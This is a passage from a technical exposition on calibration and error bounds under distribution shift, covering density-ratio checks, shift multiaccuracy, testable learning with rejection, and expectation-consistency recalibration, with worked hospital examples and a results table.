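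The range can be much wider at a single predicted value. If a quarter of the patients with a prediction of 0.8 are children, and the prediction is calibrated for the adults, the true rate among all patients with that prediction lies between 0.60 and 0.85. A hospital can calculate this range without any outcome data. To narrow it, the hospital must assume something the unlabelled records can't confirm, such as that risk changes smoothly with age.

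*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) also has a separate term for target cases outside the source's range. This term is zero if the source and target populations cover the same range of features, and the paper's algorithm relies on the term being small.

### Checking the density ratio

Where the populations do overlap, unlabelled records can show whether the density ratio is very large and whether the audited class contains a function close to it. The analyst needs feature records from both populations and can proceed as follows:

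1. Split the records from each population in half. On the first halves, fit a propensity score with a flexible model and convert its odds into an estimated density ratio.
2. Use the second halves to compare the target and source shares in regions where the estimate is high. The density ratio must be at least as large as the ratio of these shares somewhere in the region.
3. Find the function $c$ in the audited class closest to the estimated ratio. Weight the source by $c$ and compare the averages of many test functions $g$ with their averages in the target.
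4. If any averages differ clearly, enlarge the audited class, audit the predictor again on labelled source data, and repeat the check with fresh records.

Step 3 works because, for any $g$ with values between −1 and 1,

$$\big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}_S[c(X)g(X)]-\mathbb{E}_T[g(X)]\,\big\rvert=\big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}_S[(c(X)-w(X))\,g(X)]\,\big\rvert\le\mathbb{E}_S[\,\lvert w(X)-c(X)\rvert\,].$$

The right-hand side is the distance in the bound on the error from a badly chosen class. Apart from sampling error, each comparison gives a lower limit on this distance. The guarantee for the target average depends on only one test function, the predictor's own error $g=p^*-f$. If the tests include this function and no averages differ by more than $\beta$, then under covariate shift the target average is off by at most $\alpha+\beta$. The analyst doesn't know $p^*-f$, but can include functions that might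 resemble it, such as combinations of two or three features. To check calibration, the tests must also include the product of each such function with $\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=v\}$ for every predicted value $v$.

The check can miss a shift if its tests are too simple. In the surgical example, each of the four kinds of patient makes up a quarter of the source. Suppose the target contains only older smokers and younger non-smokers, half of each. In both populations, half of the patients are over 65 and half smoke, so comparing these two shares reveals no shift. But older smokers make up 50% of the target, compared with 25% of the source. The multiaccurate predictor gives an average risk of 0.50 in the target, where the true rate is 0.55. A test of age and smoking together would have detected the shift.

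Patient records can show that the density ratio is large, but a finite sample can't show that the ratio is bounded everywhere, because the sample may miss rare patients. If a region contains 2% of the target and none of 10,000 source patients, its source share is probably below 0.03%, so the density ratio reaches at least 67 there. But if a sample of 1,000 target patients contains nobody with a certain condition, such patients could still make up 0.3% of the target.

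The opposite mistake, a false alarm, can happen when the new hospital uses a different brand of scanner. The model in step 1 can then separate the two populations perfectly, so the density ratio appears not to exist. Leaving the brand out of the data fixes this only if the outcome doesn't depend on the brand once the other features are known. Checking that condition again requires outcomes from the new hospital.

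The amount of data needed can also be very large. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions about the two populations, the total sample size must grow without limit as the number of possible feature combinations grows. In some settings, most of this sample can be unlabelled target cases, and the labelled part need be no larger than for ordinary learning. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a setting in which the learner must pick its predictor from a fixed class and no amount of labelled source data can replace unlabelled target data, even under covariate shift.

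### Shift multiaccuracy

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, uses multiaccuracy to improve a standard bound for this setting. The bound concerns the error rate of a yes/no classifier $h$, not calibration. It compares $h$ with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of other classifiers and has three terms:

$$\mathrm{opt}=\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}P_S[Y\ne f(X)],\qquad \lambda=\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big(P_S[Y\ne f(X)]+P_T[Y\ne f(X)]\big),$$

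$$\mathrm{disc}=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big(P_T[h(X)\ne f(X)]-P_S[h(X)\ne f(X)]\big).$$

If $h$ is nearly optimal on the source, the older bound on its target error is $\mathrm{opt}+\lambda+\mathrm{disc}$. Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error on the source, $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier can achieve, and $\mathrm{disc}$ measures how much more often $h$ disagrees with another classifier after the shift.

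Stavropoulos defines the shift multiaccuracy error as

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big(P_T[h(X)\ne f(X)]-P_S[Y\ne f(X)]\big).$$

It is small if, for every $f$ in the class, $h$ disagrees with $f$ in the target hardly more often than $f$ is wrong on the source. Estimating it takes labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Replacing the target with the source in the first term gives an ordinary multiaccuracy error, MAE. Two inequalities connect these quantities to the target error:

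$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)\le\mathrm{MAE}(h)+\mathrm{disc},\qquad P_T[Y\ne h(X)]\le\mathrm{SMAE}(h)+\lambda .$$

The first follows by adding the change in disagreement between the two populations. For the second, take the classifier $f$ that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong in the target, either $f$ is wrong too or $h$ disagrees with $f$. The definition limits the probability of disagreement to $P_S[Y\ne f(X)]+\mathrm{SMAE}(h)$, and adding $f$'s target error gives the result. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can make MAE as small as a chosen $\varepsilon$, so the target error is at most $\lambda+\mathrm{disc}+\varepsilon$, which no longer includes the term opt.

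If source and target are the same and the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, then $\mathrm{opt}=0.1$, $\lambda=0.1+0.1=0.2$ and $\mathrm{disc}=0$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the older bound is 30% and the new one is 20%. Ordinary learning theory would guarantee 10%, so even the new bound is twice as large as necessary here.

A multiaccurate classifier can come close to this 20%. Suppose 10% of people have the outcome and no feature helps to predict it. A classifier that answers "yes" at random for 10% of people matches the outcome rate, so its MAE relative to the two constant classifiers is zero. But it is wrong $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$ of the time, while always answering "no" would be wrong only 10% of the time.

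The term $\lambda$ depends on the target labels, so nobody can estimate it from unlabelled data. For example, half of the patients might be marked in both the source and the target, with the marked patients being exactly the sick ones in the source and exactly the healthy ones in the target. Then $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Stavropoulos proves that SMAE is the largest possible gap between the target error and $\lambda$ over all ways of assigning outcomes to the target cases, so no smaller bound on that gap holds without further assumptions.

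### Learners that may refuse

In the same framework, called testable learning with distribution shift, a learner may decline to return a classifier. If it returns one, the SMAE must be at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. If the source and target features have the same distribution, the learner must return a classifier with high probability. If the distributions differ, it may decline even when the shift would have done no harm. It declines for the target population as a whole, though other researchers study learners that decline to answer for individual cases.

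One such learner first trains a multiaccurate classifier on the source. It then multiplies the classifier's answers by products of features, such as age times blood pressure, and compares the average of each result in source and target. It rejects if any pair of averages differs by more than a small tolerance. With 20 features and products of up to four factors, it makes about 10,600 comparisons. Another version uses identity testing, which checks whether the functions in a class have nearly the same averages in both populations. Both resemble step 3 of the procedure above, except that they don't weight the source.

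Passing these tests provably limits disc if the class is simple enough relative to the source features. But the tests can be slow to run. For linear classifiers and normally distributed features, Stavropoulos shows that algorithms based on estimated averages take time at least $d^{\,k/\varepsilon}$ for $d$ features and some constant $k$, so halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the exponent.

Acceptance doesn't rule out concept shift. In the example with the reversed mark, the features have the same distribution in both populations, so the learner must accept. It could then return a classifier that is wrong about every patient in the target.

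### Recalibrating for one target

Unlabelled records can also help correct a predictor for a particular target. Importance weighting fits a correction, such as a temperature, to held-out source cases weighted by the estimated density ratio. As in the turnout study, very unequal weights make the result unstable.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, avoid density ratios. Under covariate shift, the outcome rate at a given confidence stays the same if and only if the source and target cases with that confidence have the same average true probability. This is equivalent to the earlier condition that the density ratio be uncorrelated with the outcome among cases with the same prediction, so the two populations can otherwise look very different. Their training loss penalizes departures from this condition. Sort the cases into bands of confidence, and let $\pi_j$ be the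 share of target cases in band $j$. For a yes/no outcome, the loss is

$$L=\sum_j\pi_j\,\big\lvert\,\overline{p}_{S,j}-\overline{p}_{T,j}\,\big\rvert ,$$

where $\overline{p}_{S,j}$ and $\overline{p}_{T,j}$ are the average estimated probabilities of the source and target cases in that band. The estimates come from an extra output layer that learns from source labels. Training combines this loss with an ordinary one that rewards accuracy on the source.

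The method therefore depends on how good these estimates are in the target. If they were exactly right for every case, the analyst could use them as predictions, which would be calibrated under any covariate shift. The loss can be accurate even if individual estimates are wrong, since errors within a band can cancel. But where the source has few similar cases, the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction, and a loss of zero would then be misleading.

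Dong and colleagues tested the method on images of digits and objects, using one style as the target and the others as the source. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points over ten runs for some of their tests. TransCal uses importance weighting with a correction for bias, DRL trains for a range of possible shifts, and PseudoCal calibrates on blended images.

| Target and network | No correction | Temperature | TransCal | DRL | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency | Target labels |
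|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, LeNet-5 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 22.3 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS digits, ResNet-20 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 23.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Sketches, 1,000 classes, ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 27.1 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

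Expectation consistency clearly beat importance weighting in these tests, but its lead over the best rival was usually small. An ECE of 21.5 points on house numbers is still too high to rely on the probabilities. The last column, for a model calibrated with target labels, may overstate what labels could achieve, because some of its figures may not measure calibration in the target. For three models, the figures exactly match the source ECEs reported elsewhere in the paper, including the standard deviations.

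The study doesn't include a multicalibrated predictor fixed in advance, but the surgical example shows what adapting to the target can add. The multiaccurate predictor was 0.1 too low at the clinic that treats only older smokers. Accurate density ratios would put all the weight on the older smokers in the source, so recalibration would remove this error even if the audited class had not included this group. As with propensity weighting, each new target requires a new fit.

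Both kinds of recalibration still assume covariate shift, as does the guarantee for a multicalibrated predictor whose groups depend only on features. At the hospital where 35% of patients have a shadow, importance weighting would leave the shadow-only predictions at 0.75 and 0.25, and the expectation consistency loss would already be zero. Those predictions are calibrated under covariate shift but have an ECE of 0.225 under label shift. Calibration on several training hospitals doesn't by itself guarantee calibration at a new one, even when the training hospitals satisfy the general-position condition, because the theorem also assumes that the new hospital follows the same model.

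A small sample of outcomes from the new hospital would distinguish the two explanations. Among patients with a shadow, the disease rate is 75% under one and 43% under the other. With 50 such patients, the standard error of the observed rate is six or seven percentage points, much smaller than the 32-point difference.
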